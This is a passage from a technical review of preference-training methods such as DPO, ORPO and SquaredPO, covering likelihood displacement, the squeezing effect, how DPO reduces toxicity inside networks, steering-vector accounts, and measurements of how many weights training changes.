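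For longer responses, Razin and colleagues propose the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If H_w and H_l are the sums of the hidden vectors at every position of the chosen and rejected responses, then

CHES = H_w · H_l − |H_w|²

This score has the same form as the gradient condition but with the opposite sign, so a high score predicts that the chosen response will become less likely. The formula simplifies the underlying theory, which treats hidden vectors as freely adjustable and describes only the change at one instant.

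To test the score, they ranked UltraFeedback's pairs and trained models on subsets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. In every model, subsets with higher scores caused larger falls in the probability of the chosen responses, while the lowest-scoring subset raised it. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other and the similarity of their last hidden vectors, did not predict the falls.

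However, CHES partly measures length. In Llama 3 8B, more than 99% of the dot products between hidden vectors are positive, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the score. Pairs with high scores often had longer rejected responses. The researchers therefore divided by length when they used the score to filter data.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024) begin their explanation in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* with the softmax function. A gradient step that lowers one token's log-probability reduces that token's score and raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of the other tokens gets the largest increase. Because the softmax makes the probabilities add up to 1, tokens with smaller increases can lose probability even though their scores went up.

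The table shows one large step on a choice between four tokens, first when the step pushes down the least likely token and then when it pushes down the likeliest:

| Before | Pushing down the 0.01 token | Pushing down the 0.80 token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.890 | 0.744 |
| 0.15 | 0.087 | 0.198 |
| 0.04 | 0.021 | 0.047 |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

In the first case, the top token gains 0.090, of which only 0.008 comes from the rejected token. The rest comes from the two tokens in between, which the update was not meant to make less likely. In the second case, all the other tokens gain. Ren and Sutherland call the first pattern the squeezing effect, and they argue that it is strongest when the rejected response is already improbable. Rejected responses are commonly improbable when the pairs come from people or other models.

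DPO also pushes the chosen response's probability up. Where the two responses first differ, the preceding text is the same, so the pushes on all tokens other than the two that differ cancel, as they do for C in the original toy model. After that point the preceding texts differ, so the pushes no longer cancel exactly. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this and leave the full interaction to future work.

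Their experiments used Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion weights and 5,000 pairs from each of two datasets. They tracked the chosen and rejected responses as well as rephrasings, answers to other prompts and random word sequences. All of these became less probable over several passes of DPO. To find where the probability had gone, they summed the log-probabilities of the most likely next token at every position of the chosen response. In one run, this sum rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes. A longer SFT stage beforehand, which concentrates probability on fewer tokens, made the other responses lose probability faster.

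The model's most likely response may be wrong, and DPO can make it even more probable. Jian and colleagues built pairs of correct and incorrect answers to 11 × 12 but left out the model's most likely answer, which was incorrect. DPO raised the probability of the correct answers and lowered that of the incorrect ones, as intended, but it also raised the probability of the omitted answer. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) describes the same effect in models that take images as well as text, where it occurs when the rejected response is already easy to rule out but its gradient stays large.

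The two accounts are compatible, since an improbable rejected response also tends to have a large gradient. They differ on which data look risky. Under the squeezing account, pairs that the model generated itself look safer, because the model already gives those responses a fair probability. But two responses from the same model are often very similar, which makes them look riskier under the hidden-representation account.

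### Refusal training that reduced refusals

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used such self-generated pairs to try to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more harmful requests. Both models already refused most of them. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred to non-refusals, and when both responses had the same label, a reward model chose between them. The researchers trained the models with DPO on 85% of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

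| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and they dropped similarly on the test prompts. The training had no competing goal such as helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and usefulness can't explain the result.

The preference pairs caused this. The models already refused most requests, so both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. In one of Llama's pairs, about an email promoting a pyramid scheme, both responses declined and then offered other help in the same words. The label in such a pair records only which refusal the reward model scored higher. Lowering the probability of the rejected refusal also lowers the probability of refusals with similar hidden vectors, including the chosen one. Neither response complies, so the loss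 doesn't penalise the model for becoming more likely to comply, and after DPO the model wrote the email.

Refusal rates also dropped when the researchers trained only on pairs of two non-refusals. The explanation above doesn't cover that result, although these pairs also tend to have high CHES scores.

The size of the drop depends heavily on the training settings. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, repeated the test on Gemma-2B-IT with one pass over the training data at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell only from 80.5% to 77.0%. DPO can therefore fail in this way with ordinary models and data, but training on such pairs does not always cause a 41-point drop.

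### Changing the data or adding an SFT term

Razin and colleagues compared three remedies on the refusal task. They added an SFT term to the DPO loss, replaced the pairs with human-labelled ones from a varied set of models, or kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. The table shows the average change in the chosen responses' log-probability:

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rates |
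|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | fell sharply |
| DPO with SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | did not fall |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | did not fall |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | rose more than with the SFT term |

Filtering worked better than the SFT term, but it had to remove most of the pairs. Keeping up to 15% of them gave similar results, and keeping more made refusals drop again. In their gentler version of the experiment, Luo and colleagues discarded only half the pairs and still raised the refusal rate to 84.6%. Most of the discarded pairs contained two refusals or two non-refusals, so on this task a developer could get much of the same effect by keeping only pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal. CHES is more useful where no such categories exist, but Razin and colleagues did not test whether filtering with it improves general chat models.

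The SFT term can also limit a model's improvement, as it did when Gorbatovski and colleagues added this term to ORPO's odds term in a separate preference stage.

Ren and Sutherland ran SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO. This makes the rejected response more probable, and pushing down a probable response causes less squeezing. They compared the resulting Qwen1.5 1.8B model with one that had the usual SFT stage. Before DPO, the new model won 47% of comparisons. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with GPT-3.5 as the judge and 60% with Claude 3 Haiku.

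### Changing the loss or the optimiser

Jian and colleagues combine SFT and DPO in one nested optimisation and add a penalty whenever the rejected response's gradient is longer than the chosen one's. By the condition above, a small step on a single pair can't make the chosen response less likely if its gradient is at least as long as the rejected one's. The penalty encourages this but doesn't guarantee it, and steps on other pairs can still lower the chosen response's probability.

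Pipano and colleagues change the drift penalty. Their loss, SquaredPO, is DPO with a separate β for each response:

β(y) = β × π_ref(y | x) / π_θ(y | x)

As the chosen response becomes less probable, its β grows, and so does the upward push on its probability. The new loss still allows displacement. In the displaced toy state, B's β is 30 times its starting value and the SquaredPO loss is almost zero. The practical advantage of SquaredPO may be that a modest fall in the rejected response's probability is enough to make the loss small, leaving less to gain from further training. Pipano and colleagues state that their condition on the penalty is necessary to prevent displacement, but they don't prove that it is sufficient.

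Researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on Reddit summaries with DPO and with SquaredPO, making four passes through the data and adjusting small added matrices instead of all the weights. The chosen responses became less likely under both methods, but the drop was smaller under SquaredPO. Of the chosen responses that lost probability in DPO's first pass, 99.6% kept losing it in each of the next three passes, compared with only 4.2% under SquaredPO.

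Luo and colleagues leave both the data and the loss alone. Their method computes each gradient after slightly shifting the output layer's weights in the direction that makes the loss worse. This steers training towards weights whose loss is less sensitive to small changes, and it adds 2–3% to the training time. On Pythia 2.8B, the method raised the chosen responses' probability and stopped the likeliest responses from gaining. On the refusal task it worked best together with filtering:

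| Gemma-2B-IT refusal rate | Training prompts | Test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80.5% | 72.3% |
| DPO | 77.0% | 70.8% |
| DPO, shifted output layer | 81.4% | 75.4% |
| DPO, filtered pairs | 84.6% | 78.5% |
| DPO, both | 93.2% | 87.7% |

The test percentages match a set of 65 prompts, so plain DPO lost one refusal and the shifted output layer alone gained two. Only the combined method's lead is large enough to be convincing. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also attributes the drop in the chosen response's likelihood to similar or ambiguous pairs. Its method uses small trial changes to look for updates that make the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely.

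### When the fall is harmless

The probability of one exact text is a poor measure of how a model behaves. A good answer can be worded in many ways, so a model can become less likely to produce one wording while still giving good answers. In the filtered run on Llama, the chosen responses' log-probability fell by 27.7 on average. For a response of 100 tokens, that would make each token about 24% less probable. Yet this model refused more often than the one trained with an SFT term, under which the chosen responses had become more probable.

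Maximising the original objective can even require the chosen response to become less likely. Suppose the toy responses A, B and C have rewards of 0.1, 0 and 0.3. At β = 0.1, the model that maximises reward minus the KL penalty gives them probabilities of about 0.09, 0.03 and 0.88, which is close to the displaced state. A loses most of its probability because it is better than B but worse than C. If C is harmful, the same probabilities are a serious failure, yet the DPO loss on the pair of A and B is the same in both cases.

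Displacement is harmless when the responses that gain probability are at least as good as the chosen one. This is plausibly true of open-ended writing, where many answers are acceptable, and Razin and colleagues think DPO's success in general chat training suggests that displacement is often benign there. The assumption is less safe for refusals or arithmetic, where the main alternative to a right answer is a wrong one.

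The length of training matters too. Pipano and colleagues measured how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model's summaries to those of the starting model:

| Passes through the data | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

After one pass through the training data, DPO had already made many chosen responses less probable, but its summaries were no worse than SquaredPO's. By the fourth pass, DPO's summaries were clearly worse than the starting model's. SquaredPO avoided that decline but barely improved on the starting model at any point, so in this test it mainly prevented damage from training too long.

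## What preference training changes inside the network

DPO can change what a model writes while moving each weight only slightly, because the effects of many small changes can add up. For example, suppose a neuron multiplies 1,024 inputs, each +1 or −1, by weights of about 0.03 and adds up the results. If the signs follow no pattern, most of the terms cancel and the total has a typical size of about 1. If training then shifts every weight by 0.001 in the direction of its input's sign, the total rises by 1.02, about as much as its typical size.

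Each weight has changed by only about 3%, and the old and new lists of weights have a cosine similarity of 0.9994, where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction. Shifts of the same size with random signs would change the total by only about 0.03.

### The residual stream and its neurons

A network applies the same weights to every text, and the numbers it computes for a particular text are called activations. At each token position, the network keeps a vector of activations called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds its output to it. Within a layer, attention heads add information from earlier positions, and then the multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. After the last layer, the residual stream supplies the hidden vector that the model uses to score possible next tokens.

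An MLP consists of neurons. Neuron i has an input vector k_i and an output vector v_i, both made up of weights. For a residual stream x,

m_i = f(k_i · x)

MLP output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …

The number m_i is the neuron's activation, and f is a fixed function. The output vector determines which tokens the neuron makes more likely, and the activation determines how strongly. In GPT-2, f(1) is 0.84 and f(−1) is −0.16, so a neuron that is "off" still adds a small negative multiple of its output vector.

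### DPO and toxicity in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, traced how DPO made GPT-2 Medium, a small OpenAI model with 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each, less toxic. They trained a linear probe, a single vector whose dot product with the residual stream predicts whether a text is toxic. It classified 94% of held-out online comments correctly. They then selected the 128 neurons whose output vectors were closest in direction to the probe. Many of these neurons promote swear words and insults. Subtracting one of these neurons' output vectors from the last layer's residual stream lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text.

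The DPO training data consisted of 24,576 pairs built from Wikipedia sentences. In each pair, the chosen response was GPT-2's ordinary continuation, and the rejected one was a continuation that had been pushed towards toxicity. The validation loss stopped improving after about 6,000 pairs. By then the toxicity score had fallen to 0.208, and the model predicted ordinary text only slightly less well than before.

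Every parameter in the trained model, including the vectors that promote toxic words, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. That bound still allows a vector to turn by up to about eight degrees, but the toxic vectors were clearly still there, and a small edit to the trained model made its output toxic again.

After training, the toxic neurons activated less strongly. Their input vectors had barely moved, so the cause had to be the residual stream, which had shifted in a consistent direction, out of the region where its dot product with those vectors is large.

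Lee and colleagues traced the shift to neurons in earlier layers. Most of these neurons' output vectors had moved in the opposite direction, but they still contributed to the shift because most neurons are off for any given text and have small negative activations. If a neuron's activation is −0.1 and its output vector moves by −0.02 along some direction, its contribution along that direction rises by 0.002. Tens of thousands of neurons come before layer 19, which contains one of the most toxic neurons, so even contributions this small can add up.

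Lee and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the KL penalty causes the change to be spread thinly. They base this on an earlier study of fine-tuning without such a penalty, which found changes concentrated in late layers. However, the KL penalty applies to output probabilities, not weights, and a low learning rate and a short training run also keep weights near their starting values.

### How much the toxic neurons explain

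If DPO worked mainly by quieting the toxic neurons, quieting them alone should reproduce most of its effect. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this on four models, with Lee as a co-author. They ran each original model but set selected neurons to their average activations after DPO, a technique called activation patching. The table gives the resulting drop in toxicity as a share of the drop that DPO achieved:

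| Neurons patched | GPT-2 Medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 most toxic | 23.9% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 16.5% |
| all that DPO moved away from toxicity | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |

Even in GPT-2, the model Lee and colleagues had studied, the toxic neurons account for less than a quarter of the reduction. The rest comes from small changes in activation across the MLPs. A neuron's contribution to toxicity is its activation multiplied by how well its output vector matches the toxic direction. That contribution can fall in four ways, shown here with invented activations and a match of +1 or −1:

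| Output vector | Activation | Contribution to toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| toxic (+1) | 0.5 → 0.4 | 0.5 → 0.4 |
| toxic (+1) | −0.1 → −0.2 | −0.1 → −0.2 |
| opposite (−1) | 0.5 → 0.6 | −0.5 → −0.6 |
| opposite (−1) | −0.2 → −0.1 | 0.2 → 0.1 |

The earlier account covered only the first row. In Llama 3.1 8B, about a quarter of the neurons whose contribution fell belong to each row. In GPT-2, 90% of such neurons had negative activations, as in the second and fourth rows.

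Between 52% and 58% of all neurons moved away from toxicity, depending on the model, and nearly all the others moved towards it. The net reduction is therefore the difference between two large opposing sums. Patching could outperform DPO in two models, probably because it left out the neurons that had moved towards toxicity.

The four groups are the four possible combinations of signs, and together they include every neuron that moved away from toxicity. A large drop from patching them all is therefore unsurprising and isn't evidence of four separate mechanisms. The small effect of the toxic neurons is more informative. It is compatible with Lee and colleagues' claim that tiny weight changes accumulate into a shift of the residual stream, but it shows that this shift doesn't reach the output mainly through the toxic neurons.

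Yang and colleagues also showed that such small shifts are enough to reduce toxicity without any training. They changed activations by 1% in the 55% of neurons that best matched the toxic direction or its opposite. The resulting toxicity score was the same as DPO's in Llama and better than DPO's in the other three models, although the edited models reproduced reference text somewhat less accurately.

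The analysis above treats toxicity as a single direction. When the researchers used three directions in GPT-2, many neurons counted as toxic along one and anti-toxic along another.

### DPO as a steering vector

Thousands of small contributions can still add up to a simple overall change. Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *D-STEER* that DPO has nearly the same effect as adding one fixed vector, called a steering vector, to the model's hidden vector.

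Their derivation starts with a preference between two single tokens. Let h be the hidden vector, e_w and e_l the output vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens, and S the sum of the exponentiated scores that softmax divides by. Then

log π(y_w | x) = h · e_w − log S

log π(y_l | x) = h · e_l − log S

Both tokens follow the same text, so h and S are the same in both lines and log S cancels:

log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x) = h · (e_w − e_l) = h · v

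The reference model's probabilities are constants, so the DPO loss depends on h only through h · v. Its gradient with respect to h is

−β × σ(r̂_l − r̂_w) × v

Gradient descent therefore pushes h along v. Razin and colleagues used this same push to explain likelihood displacement. For a given pair of tokens, the prompt affects the strength of the push but not its direction. If e_w is (1, 0) and e_l is (0, 1), then v is (1, −1). Moving h from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.7, 0.3) raises the log-ratio from 0 to 0.4, which makes the chosen token about 1.5 times as probable as the rejected one.

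To test whether real training behaves like this, Raina and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with DPO on two conversation datasets, keeping the token vectors frozen. For each held-out prompt, they subtracted the original model's final hidden vector from the trained model's. They averaged these shifts into a vector, v*. Most shifts had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96 with v*.

They also applied singular value decomposition, which splits a collection of vectors into perpendicular directions and gives each direction a singular value measuring how much of the collection lies along it. The second singular value was typically less than a tenth of the first. The vectors were most concentrated along the first direction in layers 22 to 30.

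Shifting the original model's hidden vectors along the steering direction improved its scores from an AI judge and made it less toxic, but larger shifts made its answers drift from the question. Subtracting v* from the trained model's hidden vectors made it behave almost like the original again.

The subtraction test is weaker evidence than it seems. By definition, v* is the average difference between the two models' hidden vectors, so if the individual shifts are similar, subtracting v* must roughly restore the original vectors. The final hidden vector fully determines the next-token probabilities, so the test would then succeed however the network had produced the shift. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) cites research that draws the same distinction between manipulating a behaviour and identifying its cause.

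The shifts can still differ between prompts. At a cosine similarity of 0.94, the part of a shift perpendicular to the shared direction is 34% as long as the whole shift.

### One direction or many

In the derivation, v depends on the tokens, so different preference pairs need not share a direction. If "Yes" is preferred to "No" in one pair and "No" is preferred to "Yes" in another, their vectors are exact opposites. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) point out in *MetaSteer* that the formula gives a common direction only for a fixed pair of tokens.

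They add that for longer responses the formula is exact only where the two responses first differ, because h and S are different for the two texts after that point.

Raina and colleagues treat the token difference v and the average shift v* as the same vector, but their algebra is about v and their cosine similarities are about v*. The evidence for a shared direction therefore comes from the cosine similarities, which were measured on a couple of models and two datasets. A shared direction is plausible if the chosen responses in those datasets tend to differ from the rejected ones in the same way, for example by being more polite. More varied preferences could produce several directions.

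Other experiments suggest that one fixed direction is often too simple a description of the change. Jafari and colleagues used DPO to train small matrices added to the attention layers, to steer a model towards many different concepts. For 150 concepts, they compared the average shift these matrices produced with a standard steering vector. The two agreed well for broad changes, such as switching language or output format, and less well for changes that depend on context, such as how to frame an argument. But poor agreement with that vector doesn't rule out another fixed direction.

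In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) found that a fixed steering vector could not reduce SimPO's preference loss as far as an adapter that adjusted its correction to the input.

### Behaviour and belief

Raina and colleagues conclude that DPO teaches models to behave as if they held certain values, without believing in them. Their experiments show a large shared shift in their trained models' hidden vectors, but do not measure belief. Supporting the conclusion about belief would require a testable definition, such as whether a model answers rephrased questions consistently and draws the right consequences from its answers, and evidence that DPO leaves this unchanged. They mention this kind of consistency only as a goal for future methods.

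The movement of a model's final hidden vector also can't show whether training changed the model's view on a yes-or-no question or only its answer. The vector would have to move towards "Yes" or "No" in either case.

Some evidence suggests that DPO affects more than word choice. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a direction in the activations of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, that tracks whether the model's current attempt is going well. They built it from 300 synthetic conversations about guessing a hidden rule, comparing activations just before and just after a response satisfied the rule. Pushing activations along this direction makes the model report more confidence and backtrack less on mathematics problems.

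Jiang and colleagues then trained 50 copies of the model with DPO, each to pick one particular word from a short list. The preferred word scored highest along the value direction in 21% of trials before training, which is close to chance, and in 36.2% afterwards. When asked to use their preferred word in variable names, some of these models wrote shorter code with fewer comments, as the original model does when pushed towards high confidence, even though the training pairs had nothing to do with code. This shows that training a narrow preference can alter an internal signal that affects other tasks, though it doesn't show that the models acquired a belief.

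### Which layers and features change

In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) examined which layers produce the effect of preference training. He copied activations from Llama 3.2 1B Instruct into the base model one layer at a time, and measured how much this favoured the chosen responses in 80 preference pairs. The effect was concentrated around layer 8 of 16. At layer 9, copying only the four main directions of the activations had as much effect as copying all of them.

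This comparison does not isolate the effect of preference training, since the Instruct model had also been through SFT. A layer's activations also reflect changes in earlier layers, so a peak at layer 8 doesn't mean that the weights there changed most. Raina and colleagues instead found the strongest concentration in late layers. Yang and colleagues also found that toxicity fell most there, though they note that this may be partly because they took their probe from the last layer. These studies used different models and measurements and found no consistent location.

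Features offer a finer view than layers. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features, and many correspond to recognisable concepts. Ferrao and colleagues froze two Gemma 2 models and trained an adapter with the SimPO loss that could only strengthen or weaken features at one layer. Then they switched off its effect on different kinds of feature and measured the loss:

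| Adapter | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| complete | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| without ethics, safety and honesty features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| without style and formatting features | 5.12 | 3.21 |

The adapter lowered the preference loss mostly by changing how answers were presented. That fits the tendency of preference training to reward length, but the adapter is an imperfect substitute for ordinary SimPO. The 9-billion-parameter model scored 0% on the GSM8K mathematics problems with the adapter, while an ordinary SimPO version scored 77.8%.

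### What is known about ORPO

In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared ORPO with DPO and four other methods. They trained three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights each by adjusting small matrices added to the attention layers. They then used a linear probe to distinguish chosen from rejected responses based on the models' activations. In Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B, the probe did worse after DPO or ORPO than before training.

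To find out why, they matched features between the original and trained models. DPO had rotated many of the shared features, so that they pointed in new directions. ORPO had weakened many of them instead. This could reflect a real difference between the objectives, but the models' MT-Bench scores suggest another explanation:

| Model | Before | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.33 | 6.45 | 2.12 |
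| Qwen3 4B | 7.35 | 7.39 | 5.41 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 4.84 | 4.70 | 4.70 |

Sinha and colleagues tracked corresponding features in Llama, Qwen and SmolLM3. The feature weakened markedly in Llama and Qwen, which ORPO badly damaged, but stayed about as strong as before in SmolLM3, whose score barely changed. The weakening may therefore be a result of failed training runs. The researchers also applied ORPO to finished chat models, although its designers intended it for pretrained ones.

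Sinha and colleagues did not intervene on individual neurons or attention heads to test which ones matter. No one appears to have studied ORPO in a way comparable to the neuron-level work on DPO and toxicity, so it is unknown whether ORPO also spreads its effect over many small shifts.

### Few activation directions, many weight directions

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its output can take. If DPO shifts hidden vectors mostly along one direction, one might expect it to change each weight matrix by something close to rank 1. This doesn't follow, because the shift depends on a layer's inputs as well as its weights. Suppose the weight update for a small layer is

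ΔW = [0.1, 0; 0, 0.1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. This matrix has rank 2, the highest possible, and treats both directions equally. Its effect on three inputs is:

| Input | Shift in the output |
|---|---|
| (10, 1) | (1, 0.1) |
| (10, −1) | (1, −0.1) |
| (10, 0.5) | (1, 0.05) |

Any two of these shifts have a cosine similarity of at least 0.98 because the inputs point in almost the same direction. Activations in language models often share a large component, so a full-rank update can produce nearly parallel shifts in a language model too.

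Measurements on a limited set of prompts also leave much of the update undetermined. If a matrix maps every measured input to zero, adding it to the update does not change the observed shifts. A hidden vector in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 entries, so inputs from 1,000 prompts, taken at one position each, leave at least 3,096 independent input directions unconstrained. Changes in those directions could still affect other prompts. A matrix can also push activations in many directions that later layers cancel or do not use.

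Conversely, when Jafari and colleagues restricted every attention matrix to a low-rank update, the resulting shifts varied with the context, because attention and the later layers respond non-linearly to their inputs.

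## How many weights change

Lee and colleagues found that DPO moved every vector in GPT-2 Medium only slightly, which leaves open how many individual weights changed. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, counted the changed weights in published models. After DPO, ORPO or reinforcement learning, most stored weights had the same value as before, whereas SFT had changed nearly all of them. Later measurements of DPO confirm this contrast, but the percentages depend on which two models one compares and how one defines equal values.

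### Small, sparse and low-rank updates

Update sparsity is the share of weights that training leaves unchanged:

update sparsity = 1 − (number of changed weights) / (number of weights)

If training changes 2 weights out of 10, the update sparsity is 80%. It is easy to confuse this with the size of the update, with its rank, or with the sparsity of the model itself. Suppose a layer starts with the weight matrix

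W = [0.5, −0.2, 0.1; 0.3, 0.4, −0.6; −0.1, 0.2, 0.7]

The table shows one example of each property. Relative size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, divided by the same quantity for the weights in W.

| Property | Example | Relative size | Unchanged weights | Rank of update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small update | add [0.001, −0.001, 0.001; 0.001, 0.001, −0.001; −0.001, 0.001, 0.001] | 0.0025 | 0 of 9 | 3 |
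| Sparse update | add [0.3, 0, 0; 0, 0.3, 0; 0, 0, 0.3] | 0.43 | 6 of 9 | 3 |
| Low-rank update | add [0.3, 0.3, 0.3; 0.3, 0.3, 0.3; 0.3, 0.3, 0.3] | 0.75 | 0 of 9 | 1 |
| Sparse model | end at [0.5, 0, 0; 0, 0.4, 0; 0, 0, 0.7] | 0.62 | 3 of 9 | 3 |

The small update changes every weight, while the sparse update changes only three but is about 170 times as large. A sparse model has mostly zero weights, so it can take less space to store. In the last row, training had to change six weights to make the model sparse. As Mukherjee and colleagues point out, a model with few zeros still has few zeros after a sparse update.

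### The published percentages

Mukherjee and colleagues compared pairs of models from Hugging Face, all stored in bfloat16. They counted a weight as unchanged if its values in the two models differed by no more than 0.00001. They treated DPO, ORPO, KTO and SimPO as forms of reinforcement learning.

| Method | Model before | Model after | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Tülu 3 8B after SFT | Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 81.4% |
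| DPO | Tülu 3 70B after SFT | Tülu 3 70B after DPO | 95.2% |
| ORPO | Mistral 7B, pretrained | Mistral-ORPO-beta | 76.9% |
| SimPO | Llama 3 8B after SFT | the same after SimPO | 86.5% |
| KTO | Llama 3 8B after SFT | the same after KTO | 81.2% |
| SFT | three pretrained models | the same after SFT | 6–15% |

Even the smallest changed share involves a great many weights. The remaining 4.8% of Tülu 3 70B is more than 3 billion of them.

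The two DPO figures cover the DPO stage alone. Tülu 3 had already gone through SFT, which changed at least 85% of its pretrained weights, so comparing the pretrained model with the final DPO model would show a dense update. The ORPO figure covers all the training from pretrained model to chat model, including the effect of the SFT term in ORPO's loss. Comparing 76.9% with 81.4% therefore doesn't show which loss leaves more weights unchanged. It is fairer to compare ORPO with SFT followed by DPO, and ORPO left far more weights unchanged than that combination did. But the models, data and training settings all differ, so the loss may not be the reason.

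Training also changed fewer weights in Mistral-ORPO-beta, which Hong and colleagues trained on cleaned data, than in Mistral-ORPO-alpha, which learned from the original UltraFeedback. Mukherjee and colleagues report in their appendix that 53.2% of Mistral-ORPO-alpha's weights stayed the same. The other 46.8% changed, which is more than the 5% to 30% they give in their summary.

The main results list the 86.5% SimPO figure under Llama 3 8B Instruct, but the more detailed appendix lists 76.4% for that model and 86.5% for the version that started from Meng and colleagues' own SFT model. The table above follows the appendix.

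### How bfloat16 spaces its numbers

A bfloat16 number has 16 bits. One holds the sign, eight select a power of 2, and the other seven fix a position between that power and the next. Seven bits allow 128 positions, so the numbers from 2^e up to 2^(e+1) are 2^e/128 apart. The spacing doubles at every power of 2:

| Weight near | Lies between | Distance to the next number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.0039 |
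| 0.02 | 0.0156 and 0.0313 | 0.00012 |
| 0.001 | 0.00098 and 0.00195 | 0.0000076 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00000095 and 0.0000019 | 0.0000000075 |

The closest storable number to 0.02 is about 0.02002, and the next one up is about 0.02014. If training adds 0.00005 to a weight stored as 0.02002, the result rounds back to 0.02002. Adding the same amount to a weight near 0.001 moves it six or seven storable numbers up.

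A fixed threshold of 0.00001 doesn't follow this spacing. Above 0.00195, neighbouring numbers are more than 0.00001 apart, so every stored change exceeds the threshold. Below 0.00195, a one-step change is smaller than the threshold, so a stored weight can go from 0.000999 to 0.001007 and still count as unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme example, in which a weight doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002. This change spans more than 130 steps but is still below the threshold.

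The size of the error depends on how many small weights a model has. If the weights follow a bell curve around zero, about 8% of them have a magnitude below 0.00195 when the standard deviation is 0.02, and nearly half do when it is 0.003.

Zhu and colleagues also warn that the threshold can make an update look less sparse than it is. For example, 1024.001 and 1024.002 differ by more than the threshold, but bfloat16 stores both as 1024. In Mukherjee and colleagues' results, the threshold can only have made updates look sparser than they are, because the models were already in bfloat16 and two equal stored values differ by exactly zero.

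The paper's appendix repeats the count with a threshold of 0.00000001. This threshold misses a one-step change only in weights smaller than about 0.000002, so the new count is close to an exact comparison. The last column gives the share of the changes in the new count that the original threshold missed.

| Model | Unchanged, threshold 0.00001 | Unchanged, threshold 0.00000001 | Changes overlooked |
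|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% | 22% |
| Tülu 3 70B, DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% | 62% |
| Mistral-ORPO-beta | 76.9% | 73.2% | 14% |
| Mistral-ORPO-alpha | 53.2% | 50.4% | 6% |
| Llama 3 8B after SFT, SimPO | 86.5% | 79.5% | 34% |
| Mistral 7B after SFT, SimPO | 91.4% | 62.6% | 77% |
| Eurus 7B, KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% | 86% |

Most weights remain unchanged in all seven models, though only by a small margin in Mistral-ORPO-alpha. The models' ranking by share of unchanged weights depends on the threshold used. Eurus, an open reasoning model, ranks first at the looser threshold but below Mistral-ORPO-beta at the stricter one.

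### A measure that follows the format

Zhu and colleagues replace the fixed threshold with a relative one. They count a weight as unchanged if

|after − before| ≤ 0.001 × max(|before|, |after|)

Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers differ by at least 0.39% of the larger one, so two stored values within 0.1% of each other must be the same number. The rule is therefore equivalent to comparing the stored bits. The step from 0.000999 to 0.001007 is about 0.8%, so it now counts as a change.

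With this measure, 12 models trained with RLVR had between 36% and 92% of their weights unchanged, against 0.6% to 18.8% for three SFT models. Zhu and colleagues note that these RLVR figures are lower than the earlier reports. They measured different models, however, so the drop could have come from the models and not the measure. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, make a direct check possible, because they applied the threshold of 0.00001 to two of the same models:

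| RLVR model | Fixed threshold (Wu) | Format-aware measure (Zhu) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | 77.4% | 53.8% |
| DeepCoder 1.5B | 70.3% | 45.5% |

Changing the measure roughly doubles the share of weights that count as changed. Both papers give 2.8% for the SFT model these two started from, which is expected if SFT's changes are mostly far larger than the threshold. A fixed threshold therefore exaggerates the gap between reinforcement learning and SFT, but the gap is still wide without it.

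### DPO and ORPO remeasured

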